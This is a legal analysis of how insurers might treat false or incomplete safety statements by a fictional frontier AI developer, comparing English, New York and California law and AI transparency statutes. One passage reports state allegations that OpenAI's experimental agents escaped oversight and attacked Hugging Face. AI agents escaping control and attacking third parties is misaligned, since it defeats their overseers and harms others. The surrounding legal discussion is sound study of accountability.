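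The fictional developer promised to delay release if a model crossed a threshold, so deleting the promise from its safety framework may not in itself break it. If no model has crossed a threshold, the developer has not yet failed to do what it promised. If the model that caused the $80 million loss had crossed one and the developer released it anyway, the promise became false on the day of release. The insurer might argue that abandoning the promise in month five was enough to break it, but the wording favours the developer.

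Small changes in wording could decide whether a statement is a promise. "We will delay release" is a promise, while "we currently expect to delay release" looks like a statement of expectation, which section 353 exempts. "We intend to delay release" falls somewhere between them. If those words appear in the policy itself, however, section 445 applies, and it treats a policy statement that implies an intention to do something that materially affects the risk as a warranty that it will happen. California makes exceptions if the insured loss happens before performance is due, or if performance becomes unlawful or impossible.

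California enacted these sections in 1935, and it is uncertain how a court would apply them to a safety framework that the developer expects to revise often. New York's rule covers only statements of past or present fact, so a broken promise is not in itself a misrepresentation. A New York insurer would have to prove that the developer misstated its intention when it made the promise, unless the insurer had written the promise into the policy as a warranty.

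### Opinions about safeguards

"Our safeguards are adequate" is hard to prove false because people can reasonably disagree about what is adequate. In English law, an opinion need only be honest. In Economides v Commercial Union (1997), a man had badly underestimated the value of the belongings in his flat. The Court of Appeal held that he had not misrepresented it because he honestly believed his figure, and he did not need reasonable grounds for it. The court applied section 20 of the Marine Insurance Act 1906, and according to the Explanatory Notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, the current rule on misrepresentation is based on the same section.

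A court might expect more of a frontier developer than of a private individual. Even if it does not, an insurer could often rely on the English duty of disclosure instead. For example, a chief executive may honestly believe that the safeguards are adequate even though the safety team has warned in writing that they are not. That opinion would not count as false, but the developer would probably have to disclose the warning.

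California's position on opinions is less clear, because section 339 lets each side withhold its own judgment. The law firm Reed Smith argues in *Insurance applications seeking an insured’s subjective opinions cannot support insurer defenses* that an insurer therefore cannot rescind a policy over an answer based on opinion. It cites James River v Schenk, a 2008 decision by the federal appeals court for the western states. The insurer in that case had asked a law firm whether its lawyers knew of any circumstances that "may result in a claim". The court found that a reasonable person could read this as a request for an opinion, and held that a statement of opinion could not support a claim of legal fraud.

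Reed Smith's article argues the policyholder's side, and its conclusion goes further than the words of section 339. A right to keep a judgment private does not obviously include a right to misstate it. The section covers a developer that declines to say whether its safeguards are adequate, but a developer that calls them adequate while its executives believe the opposite is in a weaker position, because it has misstated what it believes.

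Statements of opinion often include factual claims. If a developer writes, "We believe our safeguards block 99% of attempts to obtain weapons instructions," whether it measured that 99% is a matter of fact. An insurer that asks for the measurement, its date and the method gets a statement it can check.

### Travelers v International Control Services

The closest precedent for a dispute over safety practices comes from cyber insurance. In March 2022, the electronics manufacturer International Control Services (ICS) applied to the insurer Travelers for a cyber policy. Hackers had attacked ICS with ransomware in December 2020, using an administrator's username and password. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), ICS told Travelers about that attack and said it had since improved its security.

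Travelers asked about multi-factor authentication (MFA), which makes users prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, an analysis by the law firm Taft, sets out the two main questions. In the application, Travelers asked whether ICS required MFA "for administrative or privileged access". In a separate attestation, it asked whether ICS required MFA for "All internal & remote admin access to organization's endpoints/servers". ICS answered yes to both. H-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2022) reports that the chief executive signed both documents and that someone responsible for network security also signed the application.

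The policy began on April 4, 2022, with a limit of $1 million. In May, attackers gained access to an ICS server and installed ransomware. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS used MFA only to protect its firewall, the barrier between its network and the internet, and not the server. On July 6, Travelers sued in federal court to rescind the policy. According to Reed Smith (2022), it argued that it would never have issued the policy had it known the truth.

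On August 26, Travelers and ICS jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from its inception, according to Insurance Journal. They agreed that it would cover no past, present or future claim, and that each side would pay its own legal costs. The court entered an order on those terms on August 30, according to Bortnick and Meer's *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS for Cyber Insurance Brokers*. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the answers were false, and ICS's reasons for giving up after seven weeks are not public.

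Lawyers and security specialists disagreed about who would have won. H-ISAC, a health-sector security group, thought Travelers appeared to have a strong case. Taft pointed out that the question on the application did not include the word "server", so an ordinary reader might not have realised that it covered servers. The attestation did mention servers, but Taft argued that a password combined with a security badge for the server room could also count as MFA. That argument would help ICS only if it had such an arrangement, and Travelers alleged that ICS used MFA only for the firewall.

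Taft's better argument was that both documents asked the signatory to certify the answers to the best of his knowledge and belief. In Golden Rule v Schwartz (2003), the Illinois Supreme Court held that an insurer that uses such wording must accept an answer the applicant honestly believed. Under that rule, Travelers would have had to prove that the chief executive knew the answers were wrong. Without that wording, Illinois law would have let Travelers rescind the policy over an innocent mistake that materially affected the risk.

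An AI insurer could easily make the same mistake. If a chief executive certifies "to the best of my knowledge" that the company tests every model, the insurer has only a statement of belief, which a chief executive who never asked the evaluation team might honestly hold. An insurer that wants a statement of fact should require the company to check its answers with the staff who run the tests and then certify that they are accurate.

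### How courts read an unclear question

English courts also give the applicant the benefit of genuine doubt. The leading recent example is *Clarendon Dental Spa LLP & Anor v Aviva Insurance Limited & Anor* (2025), in which the High Court ruled against another insurer, Zurich. Aviva had already settled the claim against it.

Clarendon ran a dental practice in Leeds, which it had taken over from a limited liability partnership in 2014. Two corporate members of that partnership later went into insolvent liquidation, as had an earlier owner of the building. After a fire in June 2021, Clarendon claimed on its Zurich policy for damaged contents and lost business. Zurich tried to avoid the policy, partly because Clarendon had answered no to a question on Zurich's form about whether the policyholder, or any partners, directors or relatives "involved in the business", had been declared bankrupt or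 insolvent.

The judge held that the question covered only the policyholder and its current directors, none of whom had been insolvent. He rejected Zurich's argument that "the business" meant the dental practice, whoever had run it, and that the question therefore covered the failed companies. Under Zurich's reading, he added, a policyholder would have had to investigate the partners and directors of every earlier owner, and a reasonable policyholder would not expect an insurer to want this. Even if the question had been ambiguous, Zurich could not have treated the answer as false, because it was true on one reasonable reading.

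Zurich also argued that, even if it had not asked about the failed companies, Clarendon should have volunteered the information under its general duty of disclosure. The judge held that Zurich had waived disclosure by asking a narrower question. An insurer that asks about the insolvency of particular people gives a reasonable applicant the impression that it does not want to know about anyone else's. The general warning on Zurich's form to disclose all material facts did not prevent the waiver.

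The judge decided these points without a trial and did not rule on Zurich's other allegations. His reasoning followed earlier cases in which small differences in wording led to opposite results. In one, an applicant declared that no company in which its directors had an interest had ever been insolvent, and the court held the declaration false. In cases where the insurer had not mentioned directors' other companies, the applicants won.

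Not every message from an insurer limits what the applicant must disclose. In the Scottish case Young v Royal and Sun Alliance, the policyholder argued that an email from the insurer had done so. The court rejected the argument because the email set out the insurer's terms and did not ask for information.

In England, then, asking a specific question can reduce what a developer has to disclose. Suppose an insurer asks, "Has any model you released in the past year failed a dangerous-capability test?" The developer could reasonably infer that the insurer does not want to hear about unreleased models or failures from two years ago. If the insurer had asked nothing, the developer might have had to disclose both. Specific questions carry less risk for insurers in New York, where applicants generally don't have to volunteer information anyway.

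### Writing a better question

A developer could honestly answer yes to "Do you follow your safety framework?" without telling an insurer much. "Follow" might mean complying with every requirement or acting in the framework's general spirit. If the framework leaves important decisions to managers, a decision to skip a test can also comply with it. The question also does not specify a period or a version, so a developer that rewrites its framework to remove a promise can truthfully say that it follows the new version.

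The same problem affects cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, observe that the industry's long questionnaires often miss how companies have actually set up safeguards such as MFA. A better question for an AI developer would ask about events and dates:

> For every model that you released or began to use internally in the past 24 months, please (1) give the date of release or first internal use, and the version of your safety framework in force on that date; (2) list each dangerous-capability test that the framework required, with its start and finish dates, and identify any that staff skipped, shortened or finished after release; (3) state whether the model reached a threshold in the framework, and which safeguards were working on the day of release; and (4) attach any written staff objection that remained unresolved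 on that day. Have your executives or directors considered, in the past six months, any proposal to remove or weaken a commitment in the framework? If so, please attach it. What else about the testing, safeguards or security of your models, including older and unreleased ones, would an insurer want to know?

Most of the answers would be statements of fact that the insurer could check against records. The question about proposals would also have a factual answer, so the insurer would no longer need to prove what the developer's executives privately intended. In the fictional case, if the executives had already discussed dropping the promise to delay, the developer would have to disclose the discussion or give a false answer.

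The final question is there because of Clarendon, where Zurich's general warning did not preserve its right to further disclosure. Asking about other models and earlier periods should make it harder for a developer to argue that the insurer wasn't interested in them. An English court might not accept this, so an insurer should still ask directly about everything it considers important.

Detailed questions can also put customers off. Schwarcz and Wolff found that many cyber insurers kept using questionnaires instead of better methods because they feared upsetting their customers. A developer might prefer an insurer that asks for less detail, and its broker might encourage that. But clear questions also protect an honest developer, because they make it less likely to discover after a loss that the insurer understood an answer differently. Bortnick and Meer advise policyholders to be ready to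 support their answers with evidence before they apply and whenever an insurer asks.

### Public duties as evidence

An insurer can compare an application with what the developer has told regulators and the public. A published framework is not automatically a statement to the insurer, so an insurer that relies on one should ask the developer to include it in the application. In both England and California, a spoken statement may also be a representation, such as something a chief executive says at a meeting with underwriters.

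California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) creates the most useful public record. Under section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, a large frontier developer (broadly, one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

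An insurer can find relevant dates in these documents. If the fictional developer is subject to the Act, it must publish and justify a material change to its framework by month six, and its explanation might reveal when executives began to consider the change. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the redacted information for five years. An insurer that sues over a false application could try to obtain the redacted information through the court.

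The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Under section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, a violation of these prohibitions or a failure to comply with the framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

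SB 53 and English insurance law use different tests, so a violation of SB 53 would not prove that the developer misled its insurer. SB 53 excuses a statement that was both honest and reasonable. English insurance law excuses an honest opinion even if it was unreasonable, but it does not excuse a mistake of fact, even an honest and reasonable one. A developer that sincerely but carelessly calls its safeguards adequate might therefore violate SB 53 without misrepresenting anything to an English insurer.

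SB 53 also omits much that an insurer would want to know. It focuses on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The $80 million loss in the fictional case is far smaller, as are most losses that a liability policy would cover. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the Act did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The Act also depends heavily on what developers choose to reveal. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

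California may soon require more independent checking. The state has enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for state-set standards and mandatory independent testing. The recommendations are not law, but if California adopts them, an insurer could compare a developer's answers with independent test results as well as with the developer's own publications.

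AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting with similar laws that New York and Illinois have passed. New York's governor signed its RAISE Act in December 2025. Under the terms she announced, large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for false statements. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It places the new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates New York's insurers, but that does not give insurers access to what developers file there.

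The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, send it and any updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming them, and report on each new model. They have to publish only summaries, and only when doing so helps to assess or reduce serious risks, which leaves much of the evidence with the regulator. The AI Act, which the code supports, is binding and allows the European Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties or giving misleading information in response to a formal request.

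Lawsuits by state governments may make more evidence public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how it tested experimental models. It alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Florida has also sued, and its Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings.

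These are allegations, and they concern what OpenAI told the public, not its insurers. But "we monitor our tests constantly" is a statement of fact. If a developer made that statement in an insurance application, its insurer could check it against any monitoring logs and staff messages disclosed in such a case.

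## What can the insurer do about a false or incomplete application?

An insurer can refuse a claim over a developer's false or incomplete application only if it proves that the truth would have changed its decision. If it proves this, English law usually adjusts the policy or the payment to match what the insurer would have agreed. New York and California let the insurer rescind the whole policy, often even if the developer made an honest mistake.

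The fictional case shows how much money depends on that difference. Suppose the developer's staff had never tested its most capable model, so its statement about testing was false when it signed the application. As before, the developer paid $4 million for a $50 million limit, and one of its models caused an $80 million loss.

### The steps in English law

Under section 8 of the *Insurance Act 2015*, the insurer must first prove inducement, meaning that it would have refused the contract or changed the terms if it had known the truth. Unlike materiality, inducement depends on what the insurer that sold the policy would have done. If its underwriter would have offered the same terms knowing the truth, perhaps to win a famous customer, the insurer has no remedy even if the developer lied.

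A breach is deliberate or reckless if the developer knew it was breaching the duty of fair presentation or did not care whether it was. The insurer has to prove this too. An executive who writes "we test every model" while knowing that one went untested will struggle to deny that the breach was deliberate or reckless. But an executive who leaves out a failed test because they honestly think it too minor to mention may breach the duty without doing so deliberately or recklessly.

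Schedule 1 sets out the remedies. If the breach was deliberate or reckless, the insurer may avoid the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premium. If it was neither, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done after a fair presentation:

- If it would have refused the risk on any terms, it may avoid the policy and refuse all claims, but it must return the premium.
- If it would have insisted on different terms, such as an exclusion, it may treat the policy as if it contained them.
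- If it would have charged more, it may pay only X% of what it would otherwise owe on a claim.

Schedule 1 gives the formula for X:

> X = (premium actually charged ÷ higher premium) × 100

Suppose the developer's mistake was honest, and the insurer would have charged a premium of $10 million instead of $4 million had it known about the untested model. The insurer charged 40% of the higher premium, so it pays 40% of the $50 million it would otherwise owe, or $20 million. The developer bears the other $60 million of its $80 million loss. It cannot claim 40% of the full loss because the percentage applies after the policy limit.

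The formula gives the developer the amount of cover its premium would have bought at the right price. At the right price of $10 million for a $50 million limit, each dollar of cover costs 20 cents, so a $4 million premium buys $20 million of cover. The developer has no right to restore the full limit by paying the missing $6 million after the loss.

The Explanatory Notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* confirm that an insurer can both reduce its payment and apply different terms. If it charged $4 million but would have charged $10 million for a limit of only $30 million, it pays 40% of $30 million, or $12 million.

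Three changes to the facts produce different results:

**The insurer would have refused the risk.** It pays nothing and returns the $4 million premium. The developer bears the whole loss.

If the insurer would have required outside testing had the application been accurate and complete, it may treat the policy as if it contained that requirement. If the requirement would have been a warranty and the developer arranged no outside testing, the insurer probably pays nothing, because it is generally not liable for a loss that occurs while the developer is in breach. It keeps the premium because the policy remains in force.

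The developer may still be able to rely on section 11 of the Act, which can protect a policyholder whose breach of a term had nothing to do with the loss. If the outside testers would have looked only for knowledge of biological weapons, and an agent's faulty financial transactions caused the loss, the developer could argue that the lack of testing could not have increased the risk of that loss.

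**If the misstatement was deliberate,** the insurer pays nothing and keeps the $4 million premium. It only has to show that the truth would have made some difference to the terms. If it would have charged $4.1 million, a developer that made an honest mistake would receive about $48.8 million, while one that lied would receive nothing. Almost the entire dispute would then be about what the executives knew.

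The Act applies a similar scheme when the parties amend a policy. If a developer deliberately misdescribes a new model when adding it to the policy, the insurer may end the policy from the date of the amendment. If the mistake was honest, the remedy affects only the amendment or claims from events after it. Cover for earlier events is unaffected in both cases.

### Proving what the insurer would have done

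To pay less, an insurer has to prove what premium it would have charged. The law firm Weightmans, in *Insurance Act remedies for a breach of the duty of fair presentation*, warns that this could expose insurers' pricing and underwriting models to challenge. The premium is harder to prove for frontier AI, because there are few policies and past claims from which to derive a price. The developer's expert would ask why an untested model should raise the price to $10 million rather than $5 million. At $5 million, the insurer would have to pay $40 million instead of $20 million.

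The best evidence would be a record, dated before the sale, showing how each safety answer affected the price. An underwriter who noted "no pre-release testing: refer to committee, minimum premium $10 million" would be more convincing than one who first gave that figure after an $80 million loss.

When several insurers cover a developer in layers, the Act requires each to prove what it would have done had it known the truth. The insurer of the first $10 million might have refused the risk, while the insurer of a higher layer might have charged slightly more. The same false answer could then end the first insurer's cover but only slightly reduce the other's.

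### A condition the insurer never imposed

A developer might answer the outside-testing argument by saying that it would have hired testers if the insurer had asked, so the insurer should pay in full. The Court of Appeal discussed this kind of argument in Delos, the case about the shipowning company and its nominee director.

The trial judge had found that if the company had disclosed the criminal charges against the director, the insurers would have charged the same premium but required the company to replace him. The company would have replaced him, so she concluded that the insurers would have had no remedy.

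On appeal, the insurers argued that the policy should be treated as containing the condition. They said the company had not met it, because the director had stayed in his post, and that what the company would have done was irrelevant. Lord Justice Males found this persuasive. In his view, Schedule 1 requires the court to treat the terms of the contract as changed, but not the facts.

He also saw a practical difficulty. Meeting a condition can cost money, but the Act has no rule for deducting that cost from the claim. A developer that saved $2 million by not hiring outside testers could recover in full by saying that it would have hired them, which would leave it better off than if it had told the truth.

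The Law Commission had rejected the same reasoning in a report that Males quoted. In its example, a business did not disclose a series of vehicle thefts in its area, then lost a vehicle to a thief. The insurer would have required secure parking, and the business argued that it would have complied. The Commission thought a policyholder should not be able to recover on that basis. The shipowner's barrister tried to distinguish conditions that a policyholder must meet before cover begins from those it must meet during the policy, but Males found no basis for this distinction in the Act.

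The court did not decide the point. It had already held that the company did not breach its duty, so Males said it was unnecessary to determine whether the trial judge was wrong. Browne Jacobson's *Duty of fair presentation* overstates the judgment when it says the court "decisively rejected" the policyholder's argument. A later court would probably still follow Males, because his reasoning closely fits the wording of Schedule 1. The point could be worth the full $50 million to the fictional developer.

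### Rescission in New York

Under section 3105 of New York's Insurance Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Representations by the insured* (2014), a false statement defeats a policy only if the truth would have led the insurer to refuse "to make such contract". The courts have read this to include cases where the insurer would still have offered cover at a higher price, so a developer could lose its cover in that situation.

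The clearest example is *The Mutual Benefit Life Insurance Company v. JMR Electronics Corp* (1988), which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided under New York law. JMR had insured its president's life for $250,000 at the discounted rate for non-smokers. The application stated that he had never smoked, but he had smoked half a pack a day for at least ten years. He died within a year.

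JMR argued that the insurer would have covered him at the smoker's rate, so it asked for the amount of cover that its premium would have bought at that rate. This is essentially the remedy England introduced in the 2015 Act. The court found no basis for it in New York law. It read "such contract" to mean the policy the insurer had issued, at the price it had charged. The insurer owed nothing on the claim, and the trial court had ordered it to return the premiums with interest.

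If New York law governed the fictional policy, an insurer that would have charged $10 million could therefore rescind. It would return the $4 million premium, probably with interest, and pay nothing towards the loss. The developer would lose the $20 million it could have recovered in England.

An honest mistake is no defence. In *Piller v. Otsego Mutual Fire Insurance Company* (2018), a couple had told their insurer in 2002 that they lived in a townhouse they had bought, although their daughter's family lived there instead. When they claimed for a burst pipe in 2011, the insurer voided the policy. The appeal court upheld this and rejected the couple's argument that the insurer had to prove a wilful misstatement.

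*Piller* also requires an insurer that wants to win without a trial to produce underwriting documents, such as manuals, bulletins or rules for similar risks, showing that it would not have issued the same policy. An insurer new to frontier AI may have no such rules. It could still rely on its underwriter's testimony, but would be more likely to have to persuade a jury.

Section 3105 lets an insurer undo a policy or defend against a claim, but does not entitle it to damages (Schlosser, *First Department Rules NY Insurance Law 3105 Requires All Elements*, 2017). An insurer that wants damages must sue for fraud. New York's highest court confirmed in Ambac v Countrywide that the insurer must prove every element of fraud, including that the policyholder knew its statement was false (Commercial Division Blog, *Insurance Law 3105 Does Not Relieve RMBS Insurer of Obligation to Plead*, 2018).

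### Rescission in California and other states

California also allows rescission for innocent mistakes. In *Mitchell v. United National Insurance* (2005), the California Court of Appeal held that sections 331 and 359 of the Insurance Code let an insurer rescind over a negligent or unintentional misstatement of a material fact. The insurer had relied on the misstatement, which the policyholder did not dispute.

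The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2308. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a standard instruction for juries, limits rescission by requiring the insurer to prove that the applicant knew the facts it misstated or left out. The insurer need not prove an intent to mislead, so it could rescind if the chief executive knew that the most capable model had gone untested but carelessly ticked the wrong box. But it cannot rescind if the applicant did not understand the significance of what it knew, as when an executive has seen a raw test result without realising that it showed a dangerous capability. The developer also has a defence, which it would not have in New York, if nobody whose knowledge counts as the company's knew that the model was untested. The instruction does not settle whose knowledge counts at a large company, and an insurer would argue that the evaluation team's does.

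A specific question on the application form is usually enough to establish materiality, but jurors need not believe an underwriter who testifies after the loss that the insurer would have refused the risk. The insurer does not have to connect the false statement to the claim. A California developer that wrongly said it had tested one model could therefore be left without cover for a loss caused by a different, fully tested model.

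*Kurtz v Liberty Mutual*, a 2014 decision by a federal court in California, involved a false statement about a safeguard. A company that held clients' money during property exchanges applied for insurance against theft. The insurer asked whether the company kept clients' money separate from its own operating funds. When the company answered no, the insurer said it was ineligible. The company's broker suggested that it "correct" the form, and about six weeks later it answered yes. Four insurers then each sold it $5 million of cover, one on top of another.

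The company went bankrupt, and its trustee alleged that it had misappropriated more than $35 million. The second answer was false, and the court upheld rescission of all four policies, according to *Material Misrepresentation in Application Warrants Rescission of Crime Coverage*. The insurers did not have to prove intent, and the primary insurer kept its rights even though it had not investigated the changed answer. A developer that changes "some models" to "every model" after an underwriter objects would also risk rescission if the new answer were false.

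In California, rescission requires each side to return what it received. If the fictional insurer had already paid $3 million on an earlier claim, the developer would owe back that money and the insurer would owe back the $4 million premium, so the insurer would pay the developer a net $1 million.

A single policy may contain several separate contracts. In Coca Cola Bottling v Columbia Casualty (1992), a California court held that misstatements about product liability did not affect the motor cover in the same policy. Whether the contracts are separate depends partly on whether each kind of cover has its own premium and limit. A developer that buys cyber and E&O cover together could use this argument to keep the cover to which its false statement was immaterial.

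Other states require more of insurers. Many require proof that the applicant intended to deceive, according to *Let's Call the Whole Thing Off* (Borja, Cooper and colleagues, 2018), a survey by a broker and lawyers who represent insurers or policyholders. Texas does, and also requires the insurer to give notice within 90 days of discovering the misstatement. Illinois, New Jersey and several others require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities. The insurer and the developer may therefore argue about which state's law governs the policy before they argue about test records.

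In states where an applicant need not volunteer information, an incomplete account can still be a misrepresentation. Borja and colleagues describe a dispute under Mississippi law over a dry dock that sank. The owner had sent the insurer favourable documents about the dock's condition but withheld engineers' warnings that it needed costly repairs. The Second Circuit allowed the insurer to avoid the policy, even though it had never asked for a full application. A developer that sends an insurer its best test results and omits the worst would face a similar argument.

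The table applies these rules to the fictional case. The first three rows assume an honest mistake, and the California column assumes the developer knew the true facts and understood why they mattered.

| What the insurer proves | England | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would have charged $10 million | Pays $20 million, keeps premium | Pays nothing, returns premium | Probably pays nothing, returns premium |
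| It would have required outside testing, which the developer did not arrange | Probably pays nothing, keeps premium | Pays nothing, returns premium | Probably pays nothing, returns premium |
| It would have refused the risk | Pays nothing, returns premium | Pays nothing, returns premium | Pays nothing, returns premium |
| The developer lied, and the truth would have changed the terms | Pays nothing, keeps premium | Pays nothing, normally returns premium | Pays nothing, normally returns premium |
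| It would have issued the same policy anyway | Pays $50 million, keeps premium | Pays $50 million, keeps premium | Pays $50 million, keeps premium |

### How an insurer loses the remedy

An insurer that learns an application was false or incomplete may lose the right to undo the policy if it keeps treating the policy as in force, for example by collecting premiums while it waits to see whether a large claim arrives. American courts call this waiver or ratification, and English courts call it affirmation. A related rule, estoppel, can stop an insurer from going back on a clear assurance that the policyholder has relied on.

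New York is strict with insurers that keep taking premiums after they have reason to doubt an application. In *United States Life Ins. Co. in the City of N.Y. v Blumenfeld* (2012), a woman seeking a $5 million life policy had said she was worth at least $35 million. In March 2007 the insurer received a report that she owned no property and rented a flat in a modest part of Brooklyn. It kept about $174,000 in premiums over the next two months and did not sue to rescind until April 2008. During the lawsuit, it demanded and accepted another $81,000.

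The court held that the insurer had lost its right to rescind. It rejected the insurer's excuses that its computer system could not refuse payments and that it was protecting the policyholder in case the lawsuit failed. The court also held that an insurer cannot accept premiums while reserving the right to rescind.

An insurer can also waive its right to rescind by renewing a policy after it learns that the application was false. *The Insurer's Acceptance of Premium Payments After It Learned of the Misrepresentation* (Freeman, 2020) describes another New York case, in which a building's owner had wrongly told its insurer that the building had sprinklers. The insurer discovered the truth after a fire and refused the claim, but it then waived its right to rescind by renewing the policy and taking more premiums. The insurer in *Piller* had also renewed repeatedly, but it kept its remedy because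 it did not yet know that the couple lived elsewhere.

States differ on how much the insurer must know before delay counts against it. In New York, an insurer knows enough if it has information that would lead a prudent person to inquire and it could easily have found the answer. In a Utah case that Borja and colleagues describe, the statutory deadline started only when the insurer had facts that would support its defence, not just a suspicion. New York's approach is riskier for an insurer that monitors a developer continuously. If the insurer's records show the release of a major model with no matching test report, a court might expect it to ask about the missing report at once.

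The insurer gets a reasonable period to investigate so that it doesn't have to rush its decision, according to *Continental Casualty v Marshall Granger*, a later federal decision quoted on vLex's page for *United States Life Ins. Co. v. Blumenfeld* (2012). Routine administration of the policy does not count against the insurer either. In a case on FindLaw, a federal appeals court held that an insurer had not ratified a policy by updating the customer's name and address.

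California courts look at the insurer's conduct as a whole. Under state law, a party that wants to rescind must give notice promptly and offer to return what it has received. In *DuBeck v. California Physicians' Service* (2015), Bonnie DuBeck applied for health insurance without mentioning that a clinic had examined a lump in her breast five days earlier. The insurer, Blue Shield, found out in 2006. It told her that it was cancelling her policy from that day "rather than" rescinding it, and that earlier treatment remained covered. According to her complaint, it kept $5,450 more in premiums than it had paid for her care.

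When DuBeck sued two years later, Blue Shield tried to rescind the policy. Its cancellation letter had said that it was not waiving any rights, but the California Court of Appeal held that it had waived the right to rescind, because cancelling a policy for the future implies that the policy was valid until then.

English law is less settled on these facts. An insurer affirms a policy if it knows it may avoid the policy but clearly treats it as continuing. In Delos, the trial judge thought it arguable that the insurers had done so, but neither she nor the Court of Appeal decided the point. An English insurer must also pay valid claims within a reasonable time, which includes time to investigate. It does not breach that duty merely by withholding payment while it has reasonable grounds to dispute the claim, but a court may consider how it handled the dispute.

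A reservation of rights letter helps an insurer investigate without affirming the policy. It tells the developer that the insurer has found a possible misstatement and that handling the claim does not mean it accepts the policy as valid. The insurer can then ask for test records, interview its underwriter and perhaps pay defence lawyers while it decides. The letter helps only if the insurer acts consistently with it. As *Blumenfeld* and *DuBeck* show, it does not protect an insurer in New York that takes new premiums, or one in California that confirms past cover and keeps the premiums.

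Suppose the fictional developer pays its premium in four instalments of $1 million, the last due in month ten. The insurer learns about the untested model in month nine, soon after the claim arrives. If New York law applies and the insurer accepts the last instalment, it could lose its defence to the $50 million claim. The insurer should immediately reserve its rights, refuse the instalment and, before discussing renewal, decide whether to rescind the policy.

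### Should rescission be all or nothing?

The best argument for all-or-nothing rescission is deterrence. In JMR, the Second Circuit reasoned that if a dishonest or careless applicant could always recover what an honest one would have received, that applicant "would have everything to gain and nothing to lose". For a similar reason, New Jersey's highest court refused to limit rescission to applicants whom no insurer would have accepted. It called such a limit "an incentive for dishonesty", according to Appellate Law NJ's *An Insurance Rescission Anniversary*.

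The fictional case supports this argument. Under the English formula, a careless developer with a full loss receives $20 million, the cover it paid for, if the insurer discovers its mistake, and $50 million if the insurer doesn't. If the insurer discovers half of such mistakes, the average payment is $35 million, so the developer gets 70% of the cover for 40% of the right premium. Under New York's rule, the average would fall to $25 million, because the developer would receive nothing when the insurer discovered the mistake.

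But England does not apply the formula to deliberate or reckless breaches. In England, a developer that lies loses both its cover and its premium, whereas JMR got its premiums back with interest. English law is therefore harsher on a liar if the insurer can prove the lie. It is weakest against careless developers, particularly those whose executives never asked the evaluation team whether the form was right. If courts readily treat that failure to ask as recklessness, the English rule will deter carelessness too.

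All-or-nothing rescission can also be far out of proportion to the mistake. A developer that should have paid a premium of $4.1 million could lose $50 million of cover because it paid $100,000 too little. Rescission also leaves it uninsured for every other claim under the policy, according to an article from FORC. Borja and colleagues report that courts regard rescission as drastic, are reluctant to grant it, and may use any ambiguity in the insurer's questions as a reason to refuse it. This reluctance makes the outcome harder for both sides to predict.

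New York's rule is simpler to apply because the insurer only has to show that it would not have issued the same policy at the same price. English insurers may have to prove an exact premium for a risk that nobody knows how to price well. This is a serious drawback, but an insurer can reduce it by recording its pricing rules before the sale. The English remedy is fairer when a developer has made an honest mistake about one model among many, and it still gives the insurer the price it would have charged for the cover it provides.

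The parties can change some of these rules by contract. English law lets an insurer agree to weaker remedies. The insurer may also include stronger remedies than those in Schedule 1 if the terms are clear and it draws them to the developer's attention before the sale. It cannot, however, turn application answers into warranties. In New York, a developer could ask for a clause that adopts the English formula.

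The effect of such clauses can vary between American states, so developers have reason to word them carefully. Borja and colleagues describe a Florida case in which the policy let the insurer void it for intentional misstatements. The court held that this clause replaced the state's stricter rule, which also let insurers rescind for innocent misstatements. California courts have held that similar wording leaves that right intact, so a developer there would need the insurer to waive it expressly.

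## Must the developer report safety practices that weaken during the policy?

Under English law, the developer has no general duty to tell the insurer that its safety practices have weakened once the policy is in force. It must do so only if the policy requires it, and courts read such requirements narrowly. American law generally starts from the same position, although in California a broken promise in the application may itself allow the insurer to rescind the policy. Statutes in Germany and several other countries impose a duty to report.

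### When the change happens

Suppose the fictional developer signs its application on March 1 and agrees the contract on April 1, with cover to begin on April 15. If on March 20 it drops the promise to delay releases, it must tell the insurer. The duty of fair presentation in the *Insurance Act 2015* lasts until the parties enter into the contract, and the developer can correct an answer until then. If it drops the promise on April 5, the duty has already ended, even though cover has not begun. An insurer that wants the answers to be accurate on April 15 must make that a term of the contract.

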